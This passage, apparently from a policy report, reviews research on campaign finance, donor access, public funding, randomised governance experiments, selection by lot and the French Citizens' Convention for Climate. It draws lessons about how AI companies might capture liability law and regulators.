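At the time of the *Citizens United* ruling, 23 states banned independent spending by corporations, and 15 of those also banned it by unions. The ruling forced these states to drop their bans, while the others carried on as before. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) found that the ruling raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house races by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states. *After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020)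 also found that Republicans gained.

A change in which party wins does not establish capture, since voters may have been persuaded by good arguments. Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, therefore studied the policies states adopted afterward. They compared each state that lost its ban with a weighted mix of unaffected states whose policies had followed the same path before 2010, and measured how far the two had diverged by 2016.

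In the affected states, corporate tax rates fell by about 4% relative to the comparison states, and by about 8% in the eight states that had banned spending by corporations but not by unions. A 7% tax would fall to about 6.7% and 6.4% respectively. The affected states also moved towards civil litigation rules that favour companies, such as caps on damages. Gilens and colleagues found no significant change in laws on abortion, gun control or the compulsory purchase of property. If the ruling had worked only by electing more conservatives, abortion and gun laws should have changed too.

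The tax result is in dispute. Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, used the same ruling and found no significant effect on tax rates, tax revenue or tax breaks for particular companies ten years later. Their brief for the Cato Institute reports that they also found no effect when states first introduced the bans. A cut of a third of a percentage point is so small that one method could detect it and another could miss it, so the result deserves little weight.

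Slattery and colleagues studied only taxes, so their work does not contradict the result on litigation, which is more relevant to AI than the tax result. Caps on damages and the burden of proof largely determine what a developer would have to pay when a model causes harm, so companies could weaken an AI liability law without changing the clauses that mention AI.

It is less clear how much corporations used their new freedom to spend. Gilens and colleagues report that independent spending grew by 127% in the states that lost their bans, compared with 48% elsewhere, and that corporations' share of the combined corporate and union total rose from 44% to 68%. But in state supreme court elections, Judicature's *Independent Spending in State Supreme Court Elections After Citizens United* reports that pro-union groups became much more active after 2010, while pro-business groups seem to have become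 less active.

In federal elections, rich individuals made more use of the Citizens United ruling than companies did. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) traced more than 46 million donations made between the 2004 and 2018 elections. The top 0.1% of donors included only about 1,000 people per election cycle.

| Donors | Share of contributions before the ruling | Share in 2018 | Average given per cycle before | Average given per cycle after |
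|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 7.4% | 22.7% | $32,229 | $97,807 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.5% | $97,891 | $610,705 |

Babenko and colleagues then compared survey answers about particular bills with how members of Congress voted. After the ruling, members agreed with people in the top three of 12 income brackets 2.1 percentage points more often, and with people in the bottom three 4.2 points less often. The shift occurred in both parties and was larger on taxes and spending, and among members who relied more on the biggest donors.

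The ruling affected all of Congress at once, so other changes after 2010 could explain part of the shift. Rich donors may also choose politicians who already agree with them. Babenko and colleagues therefore studied the deaths of large donors, which reduce a politician's funds for reasons unrelated to how that politician votes, and still found a link between big donors and votes. This is some of the best evidence that large donations influence national legislators, although the survey's top bracket starts at $150,000 a year and so provides little information about what billionaires in particular want.

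### Why some studies find nothing

In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch found no significant financial benefit to companies from supporting candidates with donations. They reasoned that if donations buy favours, a company should gain when a candidate it supported narrowly wins instead of narrowly losing. They examined close elections for Congress, governorships and state legislatures, and also how share prices responded as Senate candidates' prospects changed.

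American states regulate insurance closely, so insurers have a strong interest in who regulates them. Some states forbid insurers to make political donations. Fouirnaies and Fowler found no evidence that allowing these donations led to regulation more favorable to insurers.

These results are compatible with the favours in Colombia and Lithuania because contracts are much easier than laws to trade for donations. A mayor can often choose a contractor with little outside scrutiny, and only that contractor benefits. A member of Congress has one vote among hundreds, and a weaker liability law would help every AI developer, including those that donated nothing. Bills also change at early stages that leave few records, for instance when a committee drops a clause.

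Comparing winners with losers also misses any influence that a donor has over both. In Grossman and Helpman's model, an interest group pays both parties to move towards the policy it wants. If both candidates have promised to block an AI liability bill, AI companies gain nothing when one beats the other, so their share prices would not move on election night and a researcher would find no return on their donations.

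The method can also miss valuable favours to very large companies. Suppose a legislator's victory is worth $1 billion to a company with a market value of $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic had after its first day of trading. That is less than 0.06% of its value, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement in the share price.

American law may explain why the researchers found so little. A corporate political action committee can give a federal candidate only $5,000 per election, which is trivial to a large company. If the limit worked, we would expect such gifts to have no measurable effect, so the finding doesn't show what would happen without a limit.

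Finally, a company may influence officials without donating anything. Gilens and colleagues point out that independent spending by corporations and unions was only about a fifth of what state candidates raised. They think politicians respond to what a company could spend against those who cross it. If a super PAC spends $10 million to defeat one supporter of an AI liability bill, 20 others may stop supporting it, and donation records won't show that influence.

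This argument can explain away almost any null result, so it needs to be tested separately. *Citizens United* provides a test, because it made threats of unlimited spending credible in states where such spending had been illegal. The findings on taxes conflict, so the test has not settled the matter. Together, the studies show convincingly that donations buy contracts when officials have discretion. The evidence that money changes laws is weaker and comes mainly from Babenko and colleagues and from the change in litigation rules.

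### Public funding

Public funding is meant to make candidates less dependent on private donors. Maine and Arizona have offered full public funding to candidates for state office since 2000. Candidates qualify by collecting a set number of $5 contributions to show public support, then run on public money with almost no private fundraising. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported that winning margins in the two states' legislative elections had narrowed, but it could not establish that public funding was the reason.

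Both states originally gave participants extra money when a privately funded opponent or an outside group outspent them, until the Supreme Court struck this down in 2011. A candidate who accepts a fixed grant now risks being outspent by a super PAC and having no way to respond, so the grant is least attractive in the races where rich donors care most about the result.

Small-donor matching lets a candidate's funds grow with support. New York City pays candidates up to $8 for every dollar of a resident's small donation, so a $10 donation can be worth $90. Researchers at the Campaign Finance Institute and the Brennan Center compared the city's 2009 council elections with state assembly elections, which had no matching at the time. Small donors to council candidates lived in almost 90% of the city's census-defined neighbourhoods, against about 30% for assembly candidates. The two offices differ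 in other ways, so matching may not account for the whole gap.

Under a programme that voters approved in 2015, Seattle gives each eligible resident four $25 "democracy vouchers" to donate to candidates for city office. To redeem them, candidates must accept limits on private donations and total spending. The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with other cities and estimated that the programme increased the number of donors by about 350% and total contributions by 53%. The number of candidates rose by 86%, and incumbents became less likely to win.

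Fewer than one in ten eligible residents used their vouchers in any of the first three elections. The sociologists Brian McCabe and Jennifer Heerwig found that voucher users in 2017 were older, whiter and better off than the city's voters, but resembled them more closely than cash donors did. Candidates therefore depended on a broader group than before.

The programme does not limit spending by outside groups. In 2019, when seven of the nine council seats were up for election, Amazon gave about $1.5 million to the local chamber of commerce's political committee, as much as 15,000 residents could give with all their vouchers. Because outside groups were spending so much, the city released several participating candidates from their spending limits. This kept them competitive but made the campaigns more expensive.

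The chamber's committee supported seven candidates, and only two won. Amazon's spending drew so much attention that it became a campaign issue, much as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict. Vouchers do not fully explain the result, because Kshama Sawant, the socialist council member whom the committee most wanted to defeat, declined to use them and still won. The result also shows little about what Amazon could achieve by spending the same money to influence a technical rule that voters were not following.

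Similarly, in New York's 2025 mayoral election, outside groups spent tens of millions of dollars to support Andrew Cuomo or oppose Zohran Mamdani, who used matching funds and won. In both cities, public money gave other candidates enough to run a serious campaign, though it did not keep large donors out. Once a candidate can afford to reach voters, further advertising by the other side probably wins fewer votes per dollar, so a donor has to spend more to buy each favour.

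Public funding can cost less than capture. Baltrunaite estimates that corporate donations raised the price of Lithuanian contracts by almost 1% of GDP, and she therefore suggests that public funding of parties can be a good investment. Seattle's vouchers cost the city only about $3 million a year.

### Where the money goes instead

The evidence from Lithuania suggests that limits can remove some money from politics instead of only redirecting it, since individuals did not make up for the companies' lost donations. Many of those companies had wanted contracts, and presumably stopped donating when they could no longer expect them. If so, the law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan's 1999 claim that "political money, like water, has to go somewhere" (quoted by Gilens and colleagues) is not strictly true.

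Fouirnaies sets out a model by Avis and colleagues that shows when a limit still works despite some displacement. A candidate spends x on ordinary campaigning, which the law caps, and z on informal activity, which it does not. The candidate's total effort is

y = ax + bz,

where a and b measure how effective each kind of spending is. The model assumes that a is greater than b. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.6, and a cap pushes £50,000 from the first kind to the second. The money then does the work of only £30,000, so the cap has removed £20,000 of influence even though total spending has not fallen. If b were as large as a, the cap would achieve nothing.

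For American super PACs, b is probably somewhat smaller than a. They cannot legally coordinate with the candidate, and broadcasters must offer their lowest advertising rates to candidates but not to outside groups. But the ban on coordination is easy to get around. Babenko and colleagues cite a report that Paul Ryan, then Speaker of the House, visited the casino owner Sheldon Adelson in 2018 and helped explain why his party needed money. Ryan then left the room, and a colleague asked Adelson for $30 million on behalf of a super PAC and got it.

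Capping one kind of political money but not another can even increase the relative influence of the very rich. In the 2026 election cycle, an American could give a federal candidate no more than $3,500 per election but could give a super PAC any amount. A surgeon who might once have given a candidate $20,000 can give only up to the limit, while a billionaire can fund an entire advertising campaign through a super PAC. Super PACs raised $93 million in the 2010 cycle, or 3% of all federal election donations, and $1.6 billion in the 2018 cycle, or 23%.

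By 2024, more than 80% of billionaires' election spending went through channels that had been illegal before *Citizens United*, according to figures that the Roosevelt Institute (2025) cites. Some of this money might have reached politicians by other means under the old rules, but those means were more limited. The AI industry's super PACs use the same channels.

To avoid this displacement, a country would have to limit outside groups as well as candidates, and treat a company and its owners as one donor. Even then, a company could spend more on lobbyists, research that supports its position, or jobs for former officials. Campaign finance law does not count any of these as a donation.

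## Randomised experiments on access, elections and audits

When a law changes, other things often change at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the law's effect. Randomised experiments reduce this problem by using chance to decide which offices or villages get which rule. But governments rarely allow this for political rules, and most of those that did were allocating small grants and welfare payments in villages. No experiment has involved a donor able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so the results are better evidence of how influence works than of how much influence AI companies could buy.

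### Do donors get better meetings?

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports an experiment on requests for meetings with congressional offices. In the summer of 2013, the American campaign group CREDO Action wanted members of Congress to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 congressional districts, about a dozen of the group's members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting. The group emailed every office the same request, except that it described the visitors as local campaign donors to a randomly chosen third of the offices and only as local constituents to the rest.

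| Who met the group | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The member or any senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" hardly affected whether a meeting took place, but it greatly affected who came. The second row compares eight offices out of 64 with three out of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, if the label had made no difference, a gap that large would have appeared less than 1% of the time.

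The emails did not identify the visitors as donors to the legislator being contacted. An office might have hoped for a donation, feared one to an opponent, or assumed that donors knew more about the subject. Kalla and Broockman could not tell these motives apart, but the difference matters for reform because a contribution limit would weaken only the first two.

The experiment also could not show that the meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group of offices, and Congress never voted on it.

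*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, another field experiment, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, tested how municipalities in five American states responded to freedom of information requests and found no evidence that donors had greater access. The two results are compatible, because officials are legally required to answer a records request, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet. If that explains the difference, donors gain most where officials have discretion, as they did with municipal contracts in Colombia.

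The experiment in Congress is the closest in this field to national AI policy. Kalla and Broockman point out that their visitors were ordinary donors, and they expect large donors to get meetings much more easily. A leading AI developer could probably get a meeting without donating anything, because legislators want to know what it is building. The experiment may therefore be more relevant to the developer's opponents. Senior officials have little time, and a group representing people harmed by an AI product would be at a disadvantage if none of its members were donors.

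### Secret ballots and village meetings

Reformers who distrust legislators sometimes want citizens to decide directly. *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) tested this in 250 Afghan villages that were each about to receive a development grant, averaging roughly $30,000. Half the villages, chosen at random, voted by secret ballot on which projects to fund, such as wells, roads or electricity generators. The other half held an open meeting, and then an elected village council made the final choice. In both groups, the council drew up the list of options. Beforehand, the researchers asked ordinary men, male leaders and influential women which project they wanted.

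The voting rule made no clear difference to which projects were listed or funded, but it changed which project came first. In villages with meetings, the top project was the male leaders' favourite 37% of the time, and using a referendum instead reduced this by 14.5 percentage points. The top project was the influential women's favourite 25% of the time with meetings, and a referendum reduced this by 11.3 points.

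Observers recorded that about half the council members spoke at the meetings, compared with one in eight of the other men present and one in twenty of the women. In 35% of the meetings, the council members alone determined the final choice. About 40% of council members had belonged to the village elite before the councils existed.

Reducing leaders' influence did not clearly increase that of ordinary men. In villages with meetings, the top project was ordinary men's favourite 33% of the time. The estimate for referendums was 7 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could explain. Women cast about half the votes, but the researchers had not surveyed a random sample of women beforehand, so the votes may have reflected preferences that nobody had recorded. The later published version, *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), found that referendums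 also reduced leaders' influence over where projects went, but found no systematic evidence that the chosen projects did more good.

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, ran a similar experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, comparing meetings with direct votes. The villages had an average population of 2,200. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, while an average of 807 voted where there was a ballot. Each village proposed one general project and one chosen only by women. Direct votes did not change the kind of general project villages chose. They moved the women's projects to poorer hamlets, which should have helped the poor. They also seem to have moved the kind of project women chose closer to what village leaders preferred, but the evidence for this is only borderline.

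Olken attributes this to the nomination stage, because the ballot changed only the final decision. Each hamlet nominated its own projects, and leaders dominated nominations more in the poorer hamlets. A vote that gave those hamlets more power could therefore still favour their leaders' ideas.

The voting rule can also affect which options people list. In one of the three provinces, villagers drew up their lists after learning whether they would hold a vote or a meeting. Those who expected a vote listed fewer projects overall but more roads, the most popular kind.

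Direct votes made people more satisfied in both countries, by a large margin in Indonesia and a small one in Afghanistan. Beath and colleagues take this as a sign that Afghan leaders had been pursuing their own interests, not just using better information. They add that villagers were less satisfied where the village had selected a project the leaders preferred. Olken's results suggest that satisfaction is weaker evidence, because Indonesian villagers were happier even though the vote produced the same kinds of general projects as before. People may accept a decision because they took part in it, even if someone powerful wrote the list of options.

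Control over the options would matter at least as much in a national vote on AI. A government could offer voters a choice between two liability laws that are both acceptable to AI companies. But the villages are a poor guide to how the campaign would go. Beath and colleagues note that special interest groups and mass media did not distort villagers' information. Villagers could also judge for themselves whether they needed a well. Few voters could judge a clause on the burden of proof, and companies could spend heavily to promote their own interpretation of it.

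Beath and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe by Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu, in which the preferences of discussion leaders significantly affected what public meetings decided. This supports Bagg's concern about the power of facilitators.

### Electing a council, and telling it what to do

The Afghan project also compared two ways of electing village councils. Some villages voted as a single district that chose all the members, and others divided into small districts that chose one each. *Electoral Rules and Political Selection* (2016), by Beath, the economist Georgy Egorov and colleagues, reported that villages voting as one district elected better-educated members with less extreme preferences.

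Their explanation is that voters expect the council to compromise. Suppose a neighbourhood wants a moderate share of the grant, and the council will settle near the average of its members' demands. The neighbourhood then does best by electing someone who demands far more than it wants, even if a more competent candidate is available. When the whole village elects the whole council, voters have less reason to do this.

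This experiment supports large districts, which PR also uses. But the councils had no parties and the elections had no large donors, so it could not test whether PR makes a captured party easier to replace. Well-educated officials may also share the AI industry's outlook more readily than anyone else, so education does not protect against capture.

In *Do Elected Councils Improve Governance?*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013) asked whether creating elected councils helped at all. They studied 500 villages, half of which were randomly assigned a council while the other half kept only their traditional leaders. About four years later, the researchers organised deliveries of food aid and tracked who received it.

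In villages where the researchers told the elected council to manage food deliveries, more of the food reached the neediest households than in villages run by traditional leaders, but embezzlement did not fall. Where a council existed but nobody had said who was in charge, embezzlement rose, fewer people had a say, and the food was no better targeted. Embezzlement also rose in villages without a council when the researchers asked traditional leaders to share the task with women.

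Because the unclear arrangement put more people in charge, more people took a share. Beath and colleagues compare it to a common pool, from which each person takes without caring how much is left for the others.

This is a warning for anyone who would add a citizens' chamber or a new AI regulator to existing institutions. If either of two agencies can exempt a model from a safety rule, a company needs to persuade only the more sympathetic one, so an extra body protects the public against such favours only when its consent is required. The comparison is loose, because Afghan leaders were diverting food that they could hand to themselves or their allies, while an AI company would be trying to influence officials from outside.

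### How much local elites take

A rule can reduce elite influence without making people much better off if the elites were taking little to begin with. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) compared what leaders and their relatives in 400 Indonesian villages got from welfare programmes meant for poorer households with what other people who consumed about as much got.

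Formal leaders, such as village officials, and their relatives were about 5 percentage points more likely to receive cash assistance, 8 points more likely to receive free health insurance and 3 points more likely to receive subsidised rice. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 or 7 points less likely to receive each benefit.

The researchers then randomised how villages chose recipients for an expansion of another cash programme. Some villages used a government test of household poverty, and others held meetings to rank households from poorest to richest. Half of these meetings were open to everyone and half only to local leaders. Alatas and colleagues found no sign that leaders favoured themselves under any of these methods. They suggest this may be because only about 12% of households received the money. A village official who could plausibly claim a middle income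 would find it hard to claim to be among the poorest.

The total harm was also small in the programmes where formal leaders did have an advantage. Alatas and colleagues give a rough calculation for health insurance, where the advantage was largest. Leaders and their relatives made up 15% of the population, their chance of receiving insurance was higher by 0.08 on an average of 0.42, and they were 9% richer than everyone else. Capture therefore made the average recipient richer by about

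0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 = 0.003,

or 0.3%. A fuller calculation across four programmes found that ending capture would add about half a percentage point to the welfare gain, measured against perfect targeting. Collecting better data on who was poor would achieve more than 20 times as much.

These results are evidence against the assumption that elites always take whatever they can, but they are no reason to worry less about AI wealth. The loss was tiny because the leaders were barely richer than their neighbours and each could take only one household's share of a fixed benefit. The owner of an AI company may be many thousands of times richer than the average citizen, and a weak liability law could be worth billions of dollars to a single firm.

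In an earlier version of the paper, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) found that the Indonesian leaders took their share when officials handed out the benefits, not when officials drew up the lists of recipients. Similarly, a legislature could pass a strict AI law but let the regulator grant exemptions one at a time, which few people would notice.

### Inspection by lottery

Governments can also choose at random whom to inspect. In 2003, Brazil began selecting municipalities by public lottery and sending federal auditors to check how they had spent national funds. The lottery left out the largest cities.

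*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares Brazilian municipalities that had already been audited with similar ones facing their first audit. This was possible because the audit lottery selected some municipalities more than once. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. The researchers attribute most of the reduction in corruption to officials' fear of legal and other penalties outside elections.

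In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan found that mayors whose audits revealed corruption did worse at the next election, particularly where a local radio station could spread the news.

Olken had tested audits in an earlier Indonesian experiment, *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), in more than 600 villages that were building roads. Villages normally faced about a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken arranged for a random group to be told in advance that they would be audited. Engineers then took samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points, but project officials facing an audit gave more jobs to their relatives. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the project had little effect on missing spending on average.

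Olken's result shows that a high chance of inspection deters theft. It is not evidence that surprise does, because the villages knew the auditors were coming. The case for a lottery is that it makes it harder to rig who inspects whom. If a company knows who will inspect its AI models next year, it has a year to befriend that person or offer them a job. Suppose instead that the agency randomly draws one of 50 inspectors on the morning of the visit. A company that has won over five of them has a 10% chance of getting one of those five. If it approaches all 50, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting the approach, there is a 92% chance that at least one will report it.

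Choosing audit targets by public lottery also prevents officials from sparing their friends. A Brazilian minister could not keep an ally's town off the list, and an AI regulator that chose models for retesting in the same way could not skip a favoured developer.

With a 4% chance of inspection, a penalty must be at least 25 times the gain to deter someone who cares only about money. That is $25,000 for a builder who steals $1,000 of gravel, and $2.5 billion for an AI company that saves $100 million by skipping a safety test. A government that depended on the company's investment might hesitate to collect that much. More frequent inspections would allow smaller penalties.

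Audits also work best on things that can be measured. Engineers can tell that a road contains too little gravel, and an inspector can tell that a developer never ran a required test. Neither check would detect a regulator who sincerely adopted the industry's view when deciding which tests to require. Oversight juries chosen by lot would at least put such decisions before people from outside the industry, but the audit experiments did not test such juries.

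### Elected leaders and leaders chosen by lot

Several laboratory experiments have compared leaders chosen by lot with leaders chosen by their groups. The experiments concern teamwork and honesty more than capture, and their results are mixed.

In *Inspecting the Emperor's Clothes* (1998), Alexander Haslam and colleagues found that groups with randomly chosen leaders did better than groups that selected their own on survival problems, such as ranking the items most useful after a plane crash. The groups that selected their own leaders may have paid too much attention to who was in charge. By contrast, *Legitimacy, Communication, and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (2015), by Jordi Brandts, David Cooper and Roberto Weber, found that elected leaders were better than randomly selected ones at getting groups out of a pattern of low effort, which members could escape only by raising their effort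 together. This was partly because the elected leaders sent more useful messages.

*Elections and Deceptions* (2014), by Luca Corazzini and colleagues, is closer to the problem of capture because leaders in the experiment could serve either themselves or the group. Members were better off with an elected leader than with one the experimenters assigned, but only if the candidates had first made campaign promises. Many people seem to dislike breaking a promise even when nobody can punish them. Choosing leaders by lottery removes this protection, because they have made no promises.

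None of these three experiments let a rich outsider pay the leader, so they cannot show whether people chosen by lot would be easier to tempt than elected leaders, as Landa and Pevnick predict, or harder, as Guerrero expects. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning groups to choose a leader by election or by lottery, then giving one participant money to offer the leader for a decision that hurts the rest of the group. Even then, the bribes would be a few dollars, far less than a job at an AI company is worth.

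## The record of citizens' assemblies and other bodies chosen by lot

Outside the laboratory, governments have chosen people by lot to make decisions when large sums of money were at stake. The record of bodies chosen this way runs from ancient Athens to recent panels on AI. Most modern ones have had too little power for anyone to seriously try to capture them, so the most informative cases are the few in which someone rich or well organised tried.

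### Athens, Venice and Florence

Classical Athens chose more than 7,000 officials by lot, according to a figure cited in *Bridging the Gap*, Cirone and Van Coppenolle's study of lotteries in early parliaments. These officials included the members of the Council of 500, which prepared business for the assembly of all citizens. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not take part, but poor male citizens could. The lottery denied rich and well-born families the advantage they would have had in elections. Athenians still elected their generals, because they thought command required skill.

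Venice drew lots among a much narrower group. From 1268 the Great Council, whose members soon became a hereditary nobility, chose the doge, the head of state, by alternating lotteries and votes. One lottery picked 30 members and a second reduced them to nine. Those nine elected 40 others, a lottery reduced the 40 to 12, and the process continued until a final group of 41 elected the doge, so no family could know in advance whom to bribe. This protected the noble families from one another but did not protect other Venetians from the nobility.

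Florence drew the names of its chief magistrates from bags every two months. The bags held the names of guild members who had passed a vote on their fitness for office, and the draw made competing business families take turns in power. After 1434 the Medici, the richest bankers in the city, kept the lottery but gained control of the officials who filled the bags. Those officials made sure the draw produced reliable supporters, so the Medici could dominate the government without bribing the winners.

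### A lottery inside the French parliament

The French Third Republic used a lottery in choosing the budget committee of its Chamber of Deputies, and this committee rivalled the cabinet in influence. Each year a draw divided about 580 deputies into 11 groups. Within hours, each group elected three of its members to the committee. Supporters wanted to stop factions, some of them hostile to the republic, from taking over the committee.

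This weakened organised factions. If 51% of the deputies always voted together, they could take all 33 seats in a vote of the whole chamber. With random grouping, they would have a majority in only about six of the 11 groups and would win about 18 seats. Outsiders also had little time to lobby a group that had just formed and would dissolve after the vote.

Cirone and Van Coppenolle found that landowners and owners of capital, such as factories, made up between 10% and 30% of the chamber but on average less than 10% of the committee. Younger, middle-class deputies did better. In 1910 the chamber voted by 300 to 196 to let parties fill the seats instead, and wealthy deputies became more likely to be selected. The comparison covers only one parliamentary term before the reform and one after. It also measures who sat on the committee, so it can't show whether the budgets favoured the rich.

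Lotteries can weaken any organised group, including those that represent poorer people. *Choosing the Framers* (Cirone and Van Coppenolle, 2019) describes similar draws in the assemblies that wrote constitutions for France in 1789 and Denmark in 1848. The Danish lottery helped keep the radical democratic left from dominating the drafting. In Germany, parties in the imperial parliament started coordinating within the random groups almost immediately.

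Cirone and Van Coppenolle think parliaments abandoned these lotteries once parties were strong enough to want control of committee seats. Zubek and van der Togt, who study the Dutch parliament in *Committees, Lotteries and Institutional Reform*, instead emphasise the need for committees that could supply better information. If they are right, lotteries declined partly because of the lack of expertise that worries Bagg.

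### Who set up the French climate convention

The most thoroughly studied modern case is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. About 150 people chosen by lot met for seven sessions over nine months, and the convention cost €6.7 million. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports on the convention using notes and surveys by some 30 researchers who attended.

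The prime minister asked the convention how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice", and named two people from think tanks, Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana, to chair a governance committee. Pech and Tubiana appointed 13 more members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities, and two convention members joined in rotation. The committee set the agenda and invited most of the speakers.

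The committee divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and labour. This focused the convention on how people use energy and left little room for how France produces it, including the future of nuclear power. Giraudet and colleagues add that the committee did not consistently explain its choice of speakers and ignored several requests from members to invite particular people. Speakers took turns but had no chance to challenge one another's evidence.

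*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant 2021) reports that speakers also got very unequal amounts of time. A representative of the ecology ministry had 50 minutes to address the whole convention, while one from a think tank that favours shrinking the economy had five. Businesses and environmental groups could address only a small subgroup.

Many members of the appointed steering committee cared about the climate, and the volunteers were more worried about the environment than the French public was. The organisers had used quotas for age, sex, education and region, among other traits, but not for opinions on climate change. The convention was therefore unlikely to produce an agenda that suited the oil industry. But the same structure would serve an industry well if its allies ran it. They would need only eight people for a majority of the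 committee, compared with about 80 for a majority of the convention.

### How far the steering bodies shaped the proposals

The members showed their independence from experts most clearly over the carbon tax. In the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported raising it. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion among economists and said they were not there to make up for the government's failures. The convention dropped the subject, and by the last session a majority of those voting supported a five-year pause before any discussion of an increase. Most of the invited experts had probably hoped for the opposite. But a few determined members had evidently influenced the rest, so independence from experts did not mean that everyone had an equal say.

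Experts had more influence on the details. Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", so members had to write measures that were nearly ready to become law. Technical advisers assessed the members' ideas between sessions, and a group of lawyers turned them into legal language. Giraudet and colleagues saw some experts push for certain measures or dismiss others. One of the committee's chairs spoke as an expert, and a monitor responsible for impartiality gave personal opinions on some measures. Proposals on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected expert views, while those on speed limits and the food industry did not.

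Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the members remained responsible for the result. In surveys at the last session, the members agreed, saying that the steering bodies had helped to refine their ideas but had played only a limited part in proposing new ones. Their answers are reasonable evidence against open manipulation but weaker evidence about the agenda, because people can't easily tell what they would have proposed if they had heard other speakers. At the same session, 92% of the 65 members who answered named outside experts among their most important sources.

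The final votes also make agreement look stronger than it was. The organisers grouped the measures into 44 blocks and explained the voting rules only a few hours before voting began. To reject one measure, members had to reject its whole block. Most members had worked on only about a fifth of the measures and relied on colleagues for the others. They approved 43 of the 44 blocks, most with at least 85% of the vote, and rejected only a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28.

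One set of recommendations coincided with the organisers' own interests. Seven of the governance committee's 15 members came from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the advisory chamber that hosted the convention, and Macron had talked of replacing it. The final report recommended giving the chamber a new role in citizen participation, which had no direct connection with emissions. The convention's members may have come to value the chamber on their own, but an AI company with seven seats on such a committee would expect members to look on it just as favourably.

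### How industry responded

Businesses did not take the convention very seriously while it met, according to *Who's after the French "Citizens' Climate Convention"?* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021), a report by a French group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. That changed in June 2020, when the members published 149 proposals and Macron promised to support all but three. Car makers, airlines, pesticide companies and advertisers then lobbied ministers and parliament to weaken the proposals.

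Their most effective allies were often inside the government. The civil aviation authority estimated that a green tax on air fares would cost €3 billion and 70,000 jobs, and the airlines repeated the figures widely. The agriculture ministry said a proposed levy on synthetic fertilisers would threaten competitiveness. Verheecke and Petitjean argue that both assessments ignored the measures' benefits. They attribute officials' sympathy for industry to having attended the same schools, meeting often and moving into industry jobs. A lottery can keep people with such ties out of an assembly, but the ministers who receive its report still have them.

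Macron vetoed a 4% tax on company dividends because he thought it would damage French competitiveness. His veto reflects the state's dependence on private investment. The pandemic strengthened the competitiveness argument, since airlines and car makers were in serious trouble and ministers had good reason to worry about jobs.

In *The deliberative imperative, a reconfiguration of negotiations between power and interest groups?*, Baeckelandt draws on about 200 hours of observation and 20 interviews with organisers and interest groups. He similarly concludes that a process meant to give citizens a place in politics ended up revealing how much influence some interest groups have over climate law. Neither work can show what the government would have done without the lobbying, and ministers had their own reasons to avoid rules that might restart the Yellow Vest protests.

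### Two counts of the same proposals

Researchers disagree about how many of the convention's proposals the government adopted. In June 2021, Courant found that it had accepted 10% unchanged, modified or weakened 37%, and rejected 53%. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that France had implemented 20% unchanged and 51% in modified form, which leaves 29%, or about 43 of the 149 proposals, not implemented.

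The counts differ partly because Courant wrote before parliament had passed the main climate law, and governments can adopt a proposal years later. The two counts may also define "modified" and "rejected" differently. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the later study, and Tubiana, who co-chaired the convention's governance committee, was the foundation's chief executive for years. That is a reason to treat the study with care, though its three researchers describe their analysis as independent.

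A count of "modified" proposals records the same kind of success whether a proposal was substantially weakened or only slightly reworded. The convention wanted shops of all sizes to sell 50% of their products without packaging by 2030, with a first target of 25% in 2023. As the consultancy Carbone 4 noted, the government's bill required only larger stores to set aside 20% of their floor space for such products, and only by 2030. The count also gives a rule on packaging the same weight as compulsory renovation of the country's housing.

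The effect on emissions is a better measure. The government estimated that its bill would achieve half to two-thirds of the 40% target, but the official High Council on Climate thought the true effect would be lower. The members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response and gave it about 3 out of 10, though around 20 of them seem to have voted zero on everything as a protest.

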